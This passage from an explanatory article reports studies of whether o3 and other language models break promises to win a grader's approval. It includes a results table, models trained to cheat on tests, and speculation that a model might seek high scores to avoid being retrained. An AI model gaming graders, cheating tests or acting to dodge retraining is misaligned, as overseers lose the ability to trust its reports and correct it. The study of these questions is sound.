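| Only finishing the task matters | Breaks promise | Breaks promise |
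| Only honesty matters | Keeps promise | Keeps promise |
| Only leadership's wishes matter | Keeps promise | Breaks promise |
| Only the grader's approval matters | Breaks promise | Keeps promise |
| Early version of o3 | 40% broken | 24% broken |
| Late version of o3 | 87% broken | 9% broken |

The grader's approval clearly mattered a great deal to the late version. The design resembles outcome devaluation, except that the experimenters changed a belief about the grader instead of the appeal of a food. It also avoids the objection that a rat's illness is part of its history of punishment. The two late copies had the same history of reward for their actions and differed only in what they had read, so a habit of finishing tasks no matter what could not explain why one broke its promise nearly ten times as often as the other.

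Højmark and colleagues checked the method on models they had trained to please the grader, users or OpenAI's leadership. It usually identified whom each model had been trained to please, but did less well with the one trained to please users. They also used harmless matters of coding style, such as single or double quotation marks. As o3's training went on, it sided more with the grader against both users and leadership, while its choices between those two changed much less. Two models that had learned to cheat on tests also sided with the grader more than their originals did, one far more and the other slightly.

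These results come from a single training run, before OpenAI gave o3 any safety training. Reading the documents may also have changed the copies in unintended ways. But Højmark and colleagues cite separate evidence from a newer model, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5. When Anthropic suppressed the model's internal representation of the grader, its behaviour changed and it earned less reward in training, so the representation was helping to produce the behaviour.

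People who use these models every day disagree about how far such findings apply. *models may behave differently in graded episodes a tirade* accepts that models can adapt to what they think a grader wants, but distinguishes "flexible reward-pursuit" from "reward-instilled reflexes". It reports that a model will readily agree that a user dislikes some showy way of claiming success, yet keep doing it. If the model were trying to please the user, or even to fool a careless judge, it should stop. This distinction is very close to the one psychologists draw between goal-directed action and habit, and as with Bouton's rats, the same agent may do one thing for approval and another out of habit. A critic in the discussion replied that models adapt to graders more widely than this suggests, and that many users see them cheat in ordinary work.

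Even a model that does pursue the grader's approval may want it for its own sake or as a means to something else. It might, for example, have another goal and expect engineers to retrain it if it scores badly. Either model would break the same promises as long as it thought a grader was judging it. Their behavior should differ if they came to believe that scores no longer affected what engineers did to them, since only the model that wanted approval for its own sake would still have a reason to seek it. *a toy environment for exploring reasoning about reward* reports that nobody can yet tell which description fits the late version of o3, because almost any question about reward leads it to reason at length about what the questioner wants it to think.
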